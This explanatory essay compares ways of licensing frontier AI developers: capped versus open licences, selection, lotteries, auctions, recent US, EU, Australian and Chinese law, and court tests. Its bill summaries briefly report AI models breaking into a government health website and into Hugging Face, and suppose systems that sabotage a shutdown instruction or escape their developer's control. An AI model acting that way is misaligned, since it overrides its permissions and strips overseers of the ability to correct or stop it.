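# Allocating Licences for Advanced AI: Selection, Lotteries, Auctions and Challenges in Court

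## What AI licences cover and when they are scarce

A licence is official permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. Airlines, power stations, drug makers and banks need one. Since 2023 researchers, legislators and campaigners have proposed licences for companies that build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. Under these proposals a company would need permission from a public authority before training such a model, before releasing it, or both.

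Licensing is attractive because the authority can withhold permission until a developer has shown that it meets the standard. A regulator that relies on fines, by contrast, acts after a developer has broken a rule, as *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out.

Much of the debate is about which tests a model should pass and how well a company should guard it to meet that standard. If more companies meet the standard than the government is prepared to license, officials must turn away some qualified applicants, and they need a defensible way to choose which.

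### Hardware, training and deployment

A government can require permission at several points in the making of a model. Gregory Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, divides the process into three stages. First, the developer secures hardware, typically thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre, which it may own or rent from a cloud company. Second, it trains the model, which starts as a set of random values and acquires its abilities by processing very large amounts of data. Third, it deploys the model, either by offering access through a website or software interface, or by publishing it in full so that anyone can download and alter it.

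Smith, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, uses Microsoft and OpenAI to show how separate licences would fit together. Microsoft, which supplies the computing hardware for ChatGPT, would hold a licence approving its data centres for training frontier models. OpenAI would apply for a development licence to train a model at one of those sites. Once training ended, it would apply for another licence to offer the model to customers. OpenAI could therefore train a model lawfully but have no right to sell it, and it could lose its training site because of a failing by Microsoft.

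A single licence could instead cover the whole process, with conditions that the developer must keep meeting. Or the law could require a licence only for deployment and make it depend on how the developer had trained the model. The developer would then have to spend its training budget before learning whether it could release the model.

A licence that covers only deployment would miss some of the danger. Anderljung and colleagues note that someone may steal or leak a model before its release. Developers also use new models internally and test them on small groups, so development and deployment are hard to separate in practice. Some companies may never release a model and instead sell what they make with it. Smith adds that a rival country could steal a powerful model trained in a data centre with poor security.

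Some other industries also require permission at the development stage, though this is less common. Anderljung and colleagues give two American examples: experimental aircraft need a special certificate before testing, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register with the federal government and submit to inspections. They suggest that an AI development licence could require protection against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run. A deployment licence would depend more on tests of the finished model. Smith would make those tests a condition of the licence but concedes that the science behind them is at an early stage, so any pass mark set today would be uncertain.

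### Open and capped licensing

Under open licensing, every applicant that meets the standard gets a licence. Driving licences work this way, so one person passing the test does not reduce anyone else's chances. Under capped licensing, the government limits the number of licences, or the total activity they allow, and can therefore refuse a qualified applicant. Many cities have licensed taxis this way.

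An open scheme may still produce few licence holders. If only four companies can afford to meet the standard, there will be four licences, but a fifth company that qualifies will also get one. Smith warns that heavy requirements could entrench a handful of powerful firms. This can happen even without a cap on the number of licences.

The effect of a cap also depends on whether the government counts companies or activities. Anderljung and colleagues observe that a licence can attach to either. If the government caps the number of companies at five, each can still train as many models as it likes. A cap on training runs, or on training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), limits the activity itself but largely leaves open how many firms may take part.

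A government may cap the number of licences for four reasons. One is a physical shortage of chips or electricity. Companies already compete for both by price, so a shortage alone does not oblige a government to limit licences. It does when the licence includes a right to the scarce resource, such as a connection to a grid that can supply only two more large data centres.

A ceiling on total risk is harder to see, because every applicant may be acceptable individually. Suppose that each licensed developer has a probability *p* of causing a disaster each year, independently of the others. With *n* developers, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1 per cent, the combined risk is about 4.9 per cent with five developers and 18 per cent with twenty. A government that would accept no more than 5 per cent would have to stop at five, even if more had passed the same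 test. It could instead tighten the test. If *p* fell to a quarter of one per cent, twenty developers would stay under the same ceiling. These figures are invented, and nobody can yet measure *p* with any confidence. The risks would also not be fully independent if developers shared methods and therefore flaws.

Qualified examiners may also run short. Smith writes that expertise in machine learning is mostly in companies and universities, and that the federal government lacks it. Anderljung and colleagues worry that an agency with too few experts would come to depend on the industry for information and end up serving the industry's interests. An office that can examine six models a year but receives ten applications must also make four of them wait, even if the statute provides for open access.

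Finally, even where there is no shortage, a government may make a political decision to keep the number of licences small, because it finds a few companies easier to watch or because it does not want many organisations to hold the technology.

The reason for a cap affects how long it is likely to last. New power stations could end a shortage of electricity, and recruitment could end a shortage of examiners. A cap based on risk would remain until the estimate of the risk changed, and a cap set for political reasons would remain until the politics changed.

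### Four methods of allocation

When qualified applicants outnumber the licences, the government needs a rule for choosing among them.

In comparative selection, officials rank applicants on merit and license the best, much as an employer chooses among ten people interviewed for one job.

A licence lottery is a random draw among applicants who have passed any required entry test. Some oversubscribed schools also fill their last places by drawing names.

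In an auction, the licences go to the applicants who bid the most, just as a family might sell its house to the highest bidder.

First come, first served means the authority grants licences in the order applications arrive, until none are left. Concert tickets are usually sold this way.

An authority can adopt first come, first served without deciding to. For example, an office that can examine only six of its ten applications is using this method if it takes them in order of arrival.

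### Proposals since 2023

*Frontier AI Regulation* has 24 authors from universities, research institutes and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and notes that not every author endorsed every claim. It treats licensing as the most demanding of several tools. Governments would begin by developing safety standards and requiring companies to register and report. To make companies comply, they could then use voluntary certification, a supervisory authority that can impose penalties, or licences.

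Anderljung and colleagues supported licensing only for the highest-risk activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. They thought licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the risk. They also expected regulation to strengthen established companies unless its designers worked to prevent this, and suggested subsidies to help smaller organisations pay for compliance.

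In the same year Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a framework that, according to Smith, called for a licensing regime for advanced models. In his January 2024 article, Smith considered three candidates to run such a regime: the Commerce Department, which had experience of export controls on advanced hardware and software; the Energy Department, which had national laboratories and knowledge of nuclear secrets; and a new agency. He found none of them a perfect fit, and suggested that speed might be the most important quality in whichever body was chosen.

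ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a campaign group's plan for turning national AI safety institutes into regulators, attaches numbers to the idea. It has three tiers:

- a training licence for developers whose models exceed 10^25 operations of training compute, with plans for reducing risk and for shutting down a model that proves too dangerous;
- a compute licence for cloud providers and data centres that operate above 10^17 operations per second, with checks on the identity of customers and tracking of hardware;
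- an application licence for developers who build on a licensed model, with automatic approval where they add no significant capability.

The compute threshold is low relative to the training threshold. A data centre running constantly at 10^17 operations per second would take 10^8 seconds, a little over three years, to perform 10^25 operations. To finish in 90 days, it would have to be about thirteen times as fast. ControlAI's compute licence would therefore cover many sites that could not train a model above the training threshold in a commercially useful time, although several of them together might.

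ControlAI would also ban some capabilities, including superintelligence and the improvement of AI systems by other AI systems. A developer that broke a ban could lose its licences, have its systems deleted and be prosecuted. The bans would apply to everyone and would not limit how many qualified applicants could get a licence. Neither ControlAI nor Smith proposes a maximum number of licences, and Anderljung and colleagues name none in their discussion of licensing. All three describe schemes open to any applicant that meets a demanding standard.

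### The law in late 2026

Legislators have so far preferred registration, reporting and audits to licences. In the United States, most of this law comes from the states. The federal government restricted some model releases in 2026 but has otherwise relied on voluntary safeguards, and bills that would impose duties have not yet passed, according to a summary of a survey by the lawyer Jonathan Tam.

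California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers, a trade news site. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027 and also requires independent audits of compliance. Tam says the first of these annual audits will take place in 2028.

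The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* comes closest to a licence. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning, which is ten times ControlAI's figure. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenues above $500 million, which must publish and follow a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

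From 1 January 2027, under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model or other material facts change. The state opened the registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

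This resembles a licence in that the activity is unlawful without a filed statement. But the statement lists names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the section sets no safety test that a developer must pass before filing and no limit on how many may file. Its specific penalty for operating without a statement is also light, at $1,000 a day plus any unpaid share of costs. A full year of daily penalties would total $365,000, which is less than a tenth of one per cent of annual revenue for a company with revenues of $500 million.

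The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives regulators stronger powers once a company has a model. A provider must notify the European Commission of any general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model and fine the provider, and it can ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act does not require the provider to get a licence before release.

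Australia is at an earlier stage. On 10 November 2026, after an OpenAI model had broken into a government health website, its government announced that it would legislate for all frontier AI companies that wish to operate in the country. The law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties, none of which is to hold a licence: security controls, management of serious risks, independent evaluation, rapid notice of incidents, published safety frameworks, and adaptation to new standards as the technology changes. A new regulator would enforce them. The announcement included no draft bill, starting date or threshold for deciding which companies the law would cover. *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (Mayger, 2026) reported the same day that the legislation was still being written.

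China has the largest system of official clearance for AI services. Its Interim Measures, in force since August 2023, apply to generative AI offered to the public. Providers of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise society must complete a filing or a registration, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*. Filing takes place at national level and covers the AI service itself, and the provider generally has to account for its training data, security measures and content controls, according to Mondaq's legal guide *企业AI备案了吗*. Registration takes place with local authorities and covers an application that directly calls a model already on file. The same guide notes that the Measures exclude research and development that a company does not offer to the public, so they do not amount to a licence to train.

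The authorities enforce the procedure against companies that do serve the public. In April 2026 they began a campaign against misuse of AI, and missing filings and registrations were among its first targets. Mondaq's guide reports action against more than 14,000 AI products in the opening phase, for violations of all kinds.

By 31 October 2026, providers had completed filings for 1,245 services and registrations for 955 applications or functions, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) cautions that these figures count services and applications, not models or firms. Filings grew by two thirds in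 ten months, so the system does not appear to be close to a fixed limit. However, the official totals cover only completed procedures and do not show how many applicants failed or gave up.

China may add a separate control on sending AI abroad. On 16 October 2026 two ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would also cover models deployed overseas if they contain restricted technology. 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記*, a Taiwanese news article that relies on Chinese state media, reports that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax have already completed the registration for open release and overseas licensing. The commerce ministry said that most AI technologies could still be exported.

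None of these regimes, in the American states, the European Union, Australia or China, appears to cap the number of licences to train or release AI models, though this finding does not cover other countries. Practical evidence on how to refuse qualified applicants therefore has to come largely from other industries, such as broadcasting and mobile telephony, where governments have been refusing them for decades.

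## The case against limiting the number of licences

A government that sets no limit on licences never has to choose between two qualified developers. Some people who favour this would license every developer that meets a safety standard. Others would require no licence and rely on the power to stop a model if it becomes dangerous.

### Approving one model at a time

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) sets out a detailed licensing scheme for AI. Under what Salvador calls approval regulation, a company may not sell a product, and sometimes may not even develop it, until experiments have satisfied a regulator that it is safe. The scheme borrows most of its procedure from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs in the United States, and some from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration would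 run it.

The process starts while the developer is still planning its next model. The developer discusses the design informally with the agency, including which capabilities it could later show to be safe, and reports how much training compute it intends to use. Projects below 10^26 operations normally leave the process at this stage, although the agency could keep a smaller project in the process if its design is unusual.

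Above that threshold, the developer needs an authorisation before it can start training. Its application must set out:

- the model's design, training data and planned uses;
- a training timetable, with the exact number of operations;
- forecasts of what the model will be able to do at successive checkpoints, which are saved intermediate versions;
- safety measures strong enough for a model somewhat more capable than the forecast;
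- the security of every site where the developer will train or store the model.

A board of agency officials and independent experts examines the application. It checks the forecasts most closely, because they determine how much safety and security it will require. Developers have a reason to forecast accurately, since they will pay for protection they do not need if they overestimate and may have to pause training if they underestimate.

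While the model trains, the agency writes a list of requirements for its release and the developer plans an experiment to meet each one. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the agency checks the results. If the model passes, the agency issues a certificate with conditions for the model's use and instructions for keeping it safe. The agency could still order a recall later, much as the FAA grounded Boeing's 737-9 MAX in 2024.

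The agency never ranks applicants against each other. Aircraft and drug approval work the same way, and they need no cap because the danger lies mostly in the individual product. Approving one company's airliner does not make a rival's airliner more likely to crash. A second drug for the same disease may help patients who cannot take the first.

Regulators in these industries can also usually limit the harm from a mistake. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine containing a poisonous chemical used as antifreeze. More than 100 people died, but FDA staff found and removed the 234 gallons that remained. Congress responded the next year by requiring evidence of safety before sale, but did not limit the number of drug makers.

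Extra applications need not create a permanent queue. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund the FDA's reviewers, so more applications bring in more money. An AI agency could also charge fees, but money alone would not produce the experts it needed. Salvador expects few models to cross the licensing threshold at first, but warns that cheaper training methods could let many more firms reach it and overwhelm the agency.

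Proving that a model is safe is a harder problem. Engineers can test how much load an aircraft will bear, but Salvador concedes that nobody has a complete list of what a safe AI model must do, or reliable experiments to test each requirement. A developer might also use a model internally without permission. These weaknesses would remain if the number of licences were capped, since officials would still have to decide which applicants qualified.

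### Stopping a model without licensing its developer

If the tests are unreliable, making every release depend on them may block safe models and let dangerous ones through. The alternative is to leave developers free to train and release, watch them closely, and give the government a way to intervene.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed a version of this in a draft bill that it confirmed on 16 October 2026. It had experienced the alternative in June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called that step a de facto licensing regime.

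Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of a disaster that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, adds that the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it.

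The draft would require developers, even before any emergency, to test their models, publish safety plans and reports, and tell the department about serious incidents. Outside evaluators would regularly review the developers. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, developers could pay these evaluators if the payment did not depend on the result, and an evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

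This approach has advantages over a licence. A new developer can start work without waiting for official approval, and the government must present evidence to justify interfering. A judge has less reason than a minister to reward a friendly company or punish a critical one. Since the court considers one model at a time, its decision to stop a model does not depend on how many others are in use.

But the court may act too late. It can order a company to switch off a service, but it cannot retrieve a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. It may also be hard to prove that a disaster is imminent. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes criticism that the draft's damage thresholds are high and that a company it would regulate wrote it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker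 than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

### The bills in Congress

US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on 23 July. It too requires no licence to train or release a model. The Commerce Department would instead license the independent organisations that check the developers.

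The bill uses almost the same damage thresholds as Anthropic's draft but reverses the order of events. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model first, and the developer could then challenge the decision. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes two kinds of order:

- A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk and lasts up to 45 days. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
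- A final order needs a written finding and lasts up to 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only on a fresh finding.

The two orders, used one after the other, could stop a model for 135 days before the Secretary had to justify a renewal. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to prove the case, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million a day for each violation.

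The government would learn about many more problems than it could act on. For example, the bill requires developers to report any loss of control of a model, even if it harms nobody. But *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out that a suspension requires an imminent catastrophe. A pattern of smaller failures might never justify a suspension.

The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, has a lower threshold. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to slow or shut down a system after its unintended conduct had caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. It could also act if a system had sabotaged an instruction to shut down, according to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. But the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside testing.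 Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the July break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face began inside a test, with an unreleased OpenAI model. The bill might therefore not have covered the incident that drew attention to it.

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal have proposed something closer to a licence. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers to take part in an Energy Department testing programme in order to deploy models above a compute threshold, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported in October 2025. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill in September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

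None of these proposals was law at the start of December 2026. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte had hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December vote. The Democrats then won both houses of Congress, and Trahan began to rewrite the bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that she may go ahead without Obernolte.

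Her outline of 19 November would let states keep stricter laws, whereas the original would have displaced many of them. The full text was still unavailable ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The Kill Switch Act was in committee, and Anthropic's proposal was still a private draft in early November. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were working on another bill. It stalled partly because Anthropic objected to giving the Commerce Department continuing power to seek injunctions, according to unnamed sources in a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close*. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

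### Scarcity and the power of incumbents

Tom Wheeler objects to licensing AI at all, with or without a cap. From 2013 to 2017 he chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the American airwaves. In *Licensing AI is not the answer* (Brookings, 2024), he argues that radio licences had a physical justification that AI licences lack. Two stations on the same frequency in the same area interfere with each other, so the government has to stop one of them from using it. AI models can run side by side without such interference, and anyone can download some of them for free.

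Free models would also make a licence hard to enforce. The FCC still sends vehicles with direction-finding equipment to look for pirate radio stations, and under Wheeler it closed one that consisted of a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. Wheeler expects pirate AI to appear if the government licenses only the largest developers.

Wheeler also objects that licences keep competitors out, so the companies that hold them grow rich and use their money to gain political influence. The FCC originally expected broadcasters to provide diverse voices, competition and fairness in return for their frequencies. Over time, he writes, the industry persuaded the government to weaken or drop those obligations.

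Wheeler therefore distrusts the request by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that Congress create an agency to license AI above a certain scale. Altman's proposal contained no cap. Adding one would worsen the problem he describes, because a newcomer that met every requirement would still have to wait for a place or buy an existing licence holder. Licence holders would then have a strong reason to lobby against creating more places.

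Wheeler prefers standards that apply to everyone. The FCC already sets such standards for devices that emit radio signals. Even a talking Elmo doll had to meet the agency's limits on interference, but its maker did not need one of a fixed number of permits to sell it.

The pending bills try to protect newcomers in another way, by placing the heaviest duties on the largest companies. A developer falls into the FRONTIER Act's middle tier only if, over three years, it has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The top tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A smaller developer could train a frontier model and have to do little more than publish information about it and report serious incidents. That makes entry easier, but a small company with a dangerous model would receive less scrutiny.

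Wheeler's argument is strongest for models that people can already download and weaker at the frontier, where developers need large data centres and are easier for a government to find. Salvador put the cost of training the most capable models of 2024 at more than $100 million each. But cheaper models can catch up quickly. Salvador notes that a small model from late 2023 outperformed the best model of 2021, which was forty times its size. A cap based on training compute would control less and less unless the government kept adjusting it.

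### When safe projects add up to too much risk

The best answer to Wheeler is that AI developers may interfere with each other after all, through competition. If the first company to build a very powerful system would gain an enormous reward, each developer has a reason to spend less time on safety. Salvador, whose own scheme is open, accepts that more developers make this worse and cites a 2024 press report that OpenAI had pressed its safety team to rush its tests to meet a launch date.

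Salvador also cites a 2013 mathematical model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team decides how careful to be, but being careful slows it down. Extra teams can increase the danger in this model, especially when taking risks matters more than skill.

This changes the arithmetic of a ceiling on risk. Twenty developers stayed under a 5 per cent ceiling when each had a fixed risk of a quarter of one per cent a year. Now suppose that competition makes each developer's risk rise in proportion to their number, starting from a quarter of one per cent when there are five:

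| Developers | Risk for each | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 20 | 1% | 18.2% |

At these low levels, doubling the number of developers roughly quadruples the combined risk, so under the same ceiling a government could accept only ten developers instead of twenty, even if every developer had passed its test. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured how strongly competition affects safety.

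Supporters of open licensing can reasonably reply that a strict standard stops developers from skipping important precautions, however many rivals they have. A cap of five would still leave five companies racing, and even two can race hard. A cap might also keep out a careful newcomer while a careless incumbent stayed in, and it would not restrain developers in other countries.

The first part of that reply depends on the quality of the tests, because companies under pressure will tend to cut back on whatever the regulator does not check. A cap would add little if the tests were comprehensive, but today's are not, so the racing argument has some force. However, it is a clearer argument for slowing the most dangerous work than for limiting the number of companies.

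Drugs and aviation offer some precedent for limiting an activity without limiting the number of licences. The FDA can approve any number of opioid painkillers, but the Drug Enforcement Administration sets an annual production quota for each controlled drug. The FAA can approve any number of aircraft designs but limits take-offs and landings at a few crowded airports. In both cases the government approves each product separately and caps the activity only where the total amount creates a danger of its own. A comparable AI rule would license every qualified developer and limit the number or size of the largest training runs.

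### The legal test for a cap in Europe

European Union law generally requires member states to justify limiting the number of service providers. When permits are limited because natural resources or technical capacity are scarce, Article 12 of the 2006 Services Directive requires the state to choose among candidates through an impartial and transparent procedure.

A shortage of grid connections might qualify as scarce technical capacity, but a ceiling on risk fits the wording badly. The amount of danger a society will accept is a political choice, and a government could change it without finding a new resource or building anything.

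But a cap can have a basis other than Article 12. Article 11 recognises that a state may limit the number of permits for an overriding reason of public interest, which can include public safety. Article 15 allows such limits if they do not discriminate, are necessary for such a reason, and go no further than it requires. In 2015, the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 11 to Amsterdam's limited permits for passenger boats and ruled that permits capped for reasons of public interest could not last indefinitely.

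The state would therefore have to show that a risk ceiling was necessary, meaning that no less restrictive measure would achieve the same result. A rejected developer would argue that a stricter safety test would do so. The state could answer that competition undermines even strict tests, but it would need evidence. It could not argue that the market already had enough AI companies, because Article 14 forbids states to refuse a permit for lack of economic need.

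Article 55 of the European Electronic Communications Code, adopted in 2018, mainly sets out the procedure a state must follow when it limits rights to use radio spectrum. The state must give its reasons, consult the public, weigh the benefits for users and competition, and review the limit as appropriate. A government could follow the same steps for a ceiling on AI risk, although the article applies only to spectrum. The Code leaves the number of telecommunications companies open in principle and limits access to the frequencies. Opponents of a cap on AI developers would prefer something close to this arrangement.

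Neither law fits AI neatly. The Services Directive covers services that companies normally provide for payment, so it could cover paid access to a model but is less likely to cover a company that trains a model only for its own use. The Directive also binds only the member states, so it would not stop the EU itself from adopting a cap.

A member state that capped licences would probably meet other obstacles first. The E-Commerce Directive of 2000 forbids states to require prior permission specifically for online services. The AI Act is meant to prevent states from adding their own restrictions on developing, selling or using AI systems unless the Act allows them, although national security remains a matter for the states. An EU-wide cap would need new European legislation. The Court of Justice would then ask whether the cap was proportionate and respected the freedom to conduct a business,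 and it usually gives EU legislators wide discretion on complex technical questions.

### The American test

American courts ask much less of a legislature that limits entry to an ordinary business. Under the rational-basis test, an economic law survives a claim of unequal or arbitrary treatment if a court can think of a legitimate purpose that the law might reasonably serve. The government does not have to prove that the law works. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Supreme Court said its justification for the law could rest on speculation without evidence.

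Courts can uphold rules that protect incumbents. In 1972 New Orleans banned food carts from its historic French Quarter but exempted vendors who had worked there for at least eight years, and only two qualified. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in *City of New Orleans v. Dukes* (1976) because the city could reasonably think that established vendors had become part of the district's character.

A federal appeals court applied the same test to Kentucky's limits on home healthcare agencies in *Tiwari v. Friedlander* (2022). The state had refused a new agency because, under its rules, the area did not need another. The judges doubted that the policy was wise but upheld it.

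This tolerance has limits. In 2013 another appeals court struck down a Louisiana rule that allowed only licensed funeral businesses to sell coffins in the state. A group of monks wanted to sell wooden coffins they had made, and the court found that the rule did nothing except protect the funeral industry. Some other appeals courts, however, accept economic protection as a legitimate purpose in itself.

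Congress could probably satisfy the rational-basis test with a cap of five frontier developers if it cited the danger of a race or the difficulty of supervising more than five. Good evidence that a stricter safety test would work better than a cap would not be enough for a rejected company to win. It would have a better chance if it could show that the licence restricted speech, or that an agency had imposed the cap without authority from Congress.

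## The case for letting officials choose the best applicants

If a government will license only five frontier developers and nine pass its safety test, many people would want the licences to go to the five safest. Comparative selection, in which officials rank applicants on merit, is meant to achieve that.

### What a pass mark leaves out

Applicants can pass the same test by very different margins. Smith lists precautions that a licence might require, including secure buildings and hardware, limits on which employees can access a model, and programmes to detect disloyal staff. He would also protect the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which a thief would need to copy the model. Two developers could have all these precautions on paper, but one might rehearse its response to a break-in every month while the other has just bought its equipment and has nobody who knows how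 to use it. An experienced inspector who visited both sites would notice the difference, but a pass-or-fail rule would treat them as equals.

Ranking also gives developers a reason to exceed the standard. Further spending on safety does not help an application that has already passed a fixed test, but in a contest a developer does not know what its rivals will offer, so it may do more. Some of the pressure that makes developers rush would then push them to be careful, or at least to look careful, depending on how well officials can tell the difference.

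Officials can also act on secret intelligence. A security service may know that an applicant's main investor works for a hostile government, or that foreign hackers are inside the applicant's network, but be unable to publish the evidence. Officials who can see that intelligence could reject the application, whereas the same company might win a licence in an auction open to any bidder with a clean public record.

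However, a government could use the same intelligence in an entry test and then hold an auction or a draw among the applicants that passed. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct, because a company cannot answer an accusation it has not seen.

All of this requires capable officials. Smith suggests that contractors could supply some of the expertise, but that the agency would eventually need its own specialists in machine learning, cybersecurity and computer engineering, and enough computing power to run experiments. A contest would need even more expertise than the open scheme he describes, because telling a good developer from a slightly better one is harder than spotting a bad one.

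### From applications to a ranking

In a well-run contest, the authority publishes its criteria and their weights before anyone applies. Assessors then score every application on each criterion and write down their reasons. The authority adds up the weighted scores, awards the licences and tells the losers why they lost. A British government form for judging research proposals, *Evaluation criteria and marking of applications*, follows this pattern, with percentage weights for the criteria and a request for assessors to justify their scores in writing.

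Suppose two developers compete for one licence. Officials score each out of 100 on safety and on capacity, meaning the staff, money and computing power to carry out its plans.

| Applicant | Safety | Capacity | Total with 70/30 weights | Total with 60/40 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 81 | 78 |
| B | 75 | 90 | 79.5 | 81 |

With 70 per cent of the weight on safety, A's total is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 = 81, and A wins. With 60 per cent on safety, B wins. Both applicants score 80 when safety has two thirds of the weight, so A wins above that share and B wins below it.

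The authority should therefore set and publish the weights before it sees the applications, or officials could choose weights that favour a particular company. Publishing them early does not determine which weights are right, because that depends on a political decision about how much safety the government would give up for extra capacity.

A minimum score would limit such trade-offs. If the authority required a safety score of at least 80, it would reject B under either set of weights, however much capacity B had.

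The scores also need to be accurate. With 70/30 weights, A would lose if assessors scored its safety at 87 instead of 90. Losing applicants for cannabis licences and lottery franchises have gone to court over how officials scored them.

Errors of this size could easily decide the contest. Suppose that 90 and 75 are the true safety scores, but assessors' marks vary around them with a standard deviation of 5 points, independently for each applicant. The difference between the two totals would then have a standard deviation of 0.7 × 5 × √2, or about 4.95 points, more than three times A's lead of 1.5. If the errors follow a bell curve, B would win about 38 per cent of the time.

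Averaging the marks of four independent assessors would halve the error and cut B's chance to about 27 per cent, but it would not help if all four relied on the same faulty test.

### Broadcast hearings in the United States

American regulators used comparative selection to license radio and television stations for about half a century. This was the longest test of the method, and much of it went badly.

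The contests took their legal form from a dispute in Michigan. In 1944 Fetzer Broadcasting applied to open a station in Grand Rapids. Ashbacker Radio then applied to move its Muskegon station to the same frequency, where the two stations would have interfered with each other. The FCC granted Fetzer's application without a hearing and offered Ashbacker a hearing on its own application afterwards.

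In *Ashbacker Radio Corp. v. FCC* (1945), the Supreme Court ruled that when granting one valid application would rule out another, the FCC must hear both before it grants either. The Communications Act entitled applicants to a hearing before refusal, but the FCC had already granted the frequency to a rival, so Ashbacker had little to gain from a hearing. The Court would not let the FCC reduce that right to a formality.

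The ruling was fair to latecomers, but it made the process slow. Each contest resembled a trial, in which applicants called witnesses and questioned their rivals' witnesses. After the hearing examiner's decision, the losers could appeal to the FCC's commissioners and then to the courts. A statute that promised a hearing to every rejected AI developer could slow AI licensing in the same way. With five licences and nine qualified applicants, the agency might have to hear all nine cases together.

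The FCC also struggled to say what made one applicant better than another. Critics, including the federal judge Henry Friendly, complained that it applied its standards inconsistently. In 1965 it issued a policy statement with two aims: the best practicable service to the public, and the widest spread of control over the media. The main criteria were:

- how many other media outlets the applicant owned;
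- whether the owners would work full-time at the station;
- the programmes they proposed;
- their past record in broadcasting;
- efficient use of the frequency;
- the applicant's character.

The statement set no numerical weights, so each case still depended on how the decision-makers balanced the criteria.

Such decisions attracted improper influence because they were valuable and hard to check. Commissioner Richard Mack resigned in 1958 after a congressional inquiry found that he had received money from a friend who had lobbied him on behalf of the winner of a Miami television licence. In Boston, the owner of the *Herald Traveler* newspaper won channel 5 in 1957. The case reopened after evidence emerged of private contacts between the newspaper's publisher and the FCC's chairman. The company lost the channel to a rival in 1969, and its station left the air in 1972.

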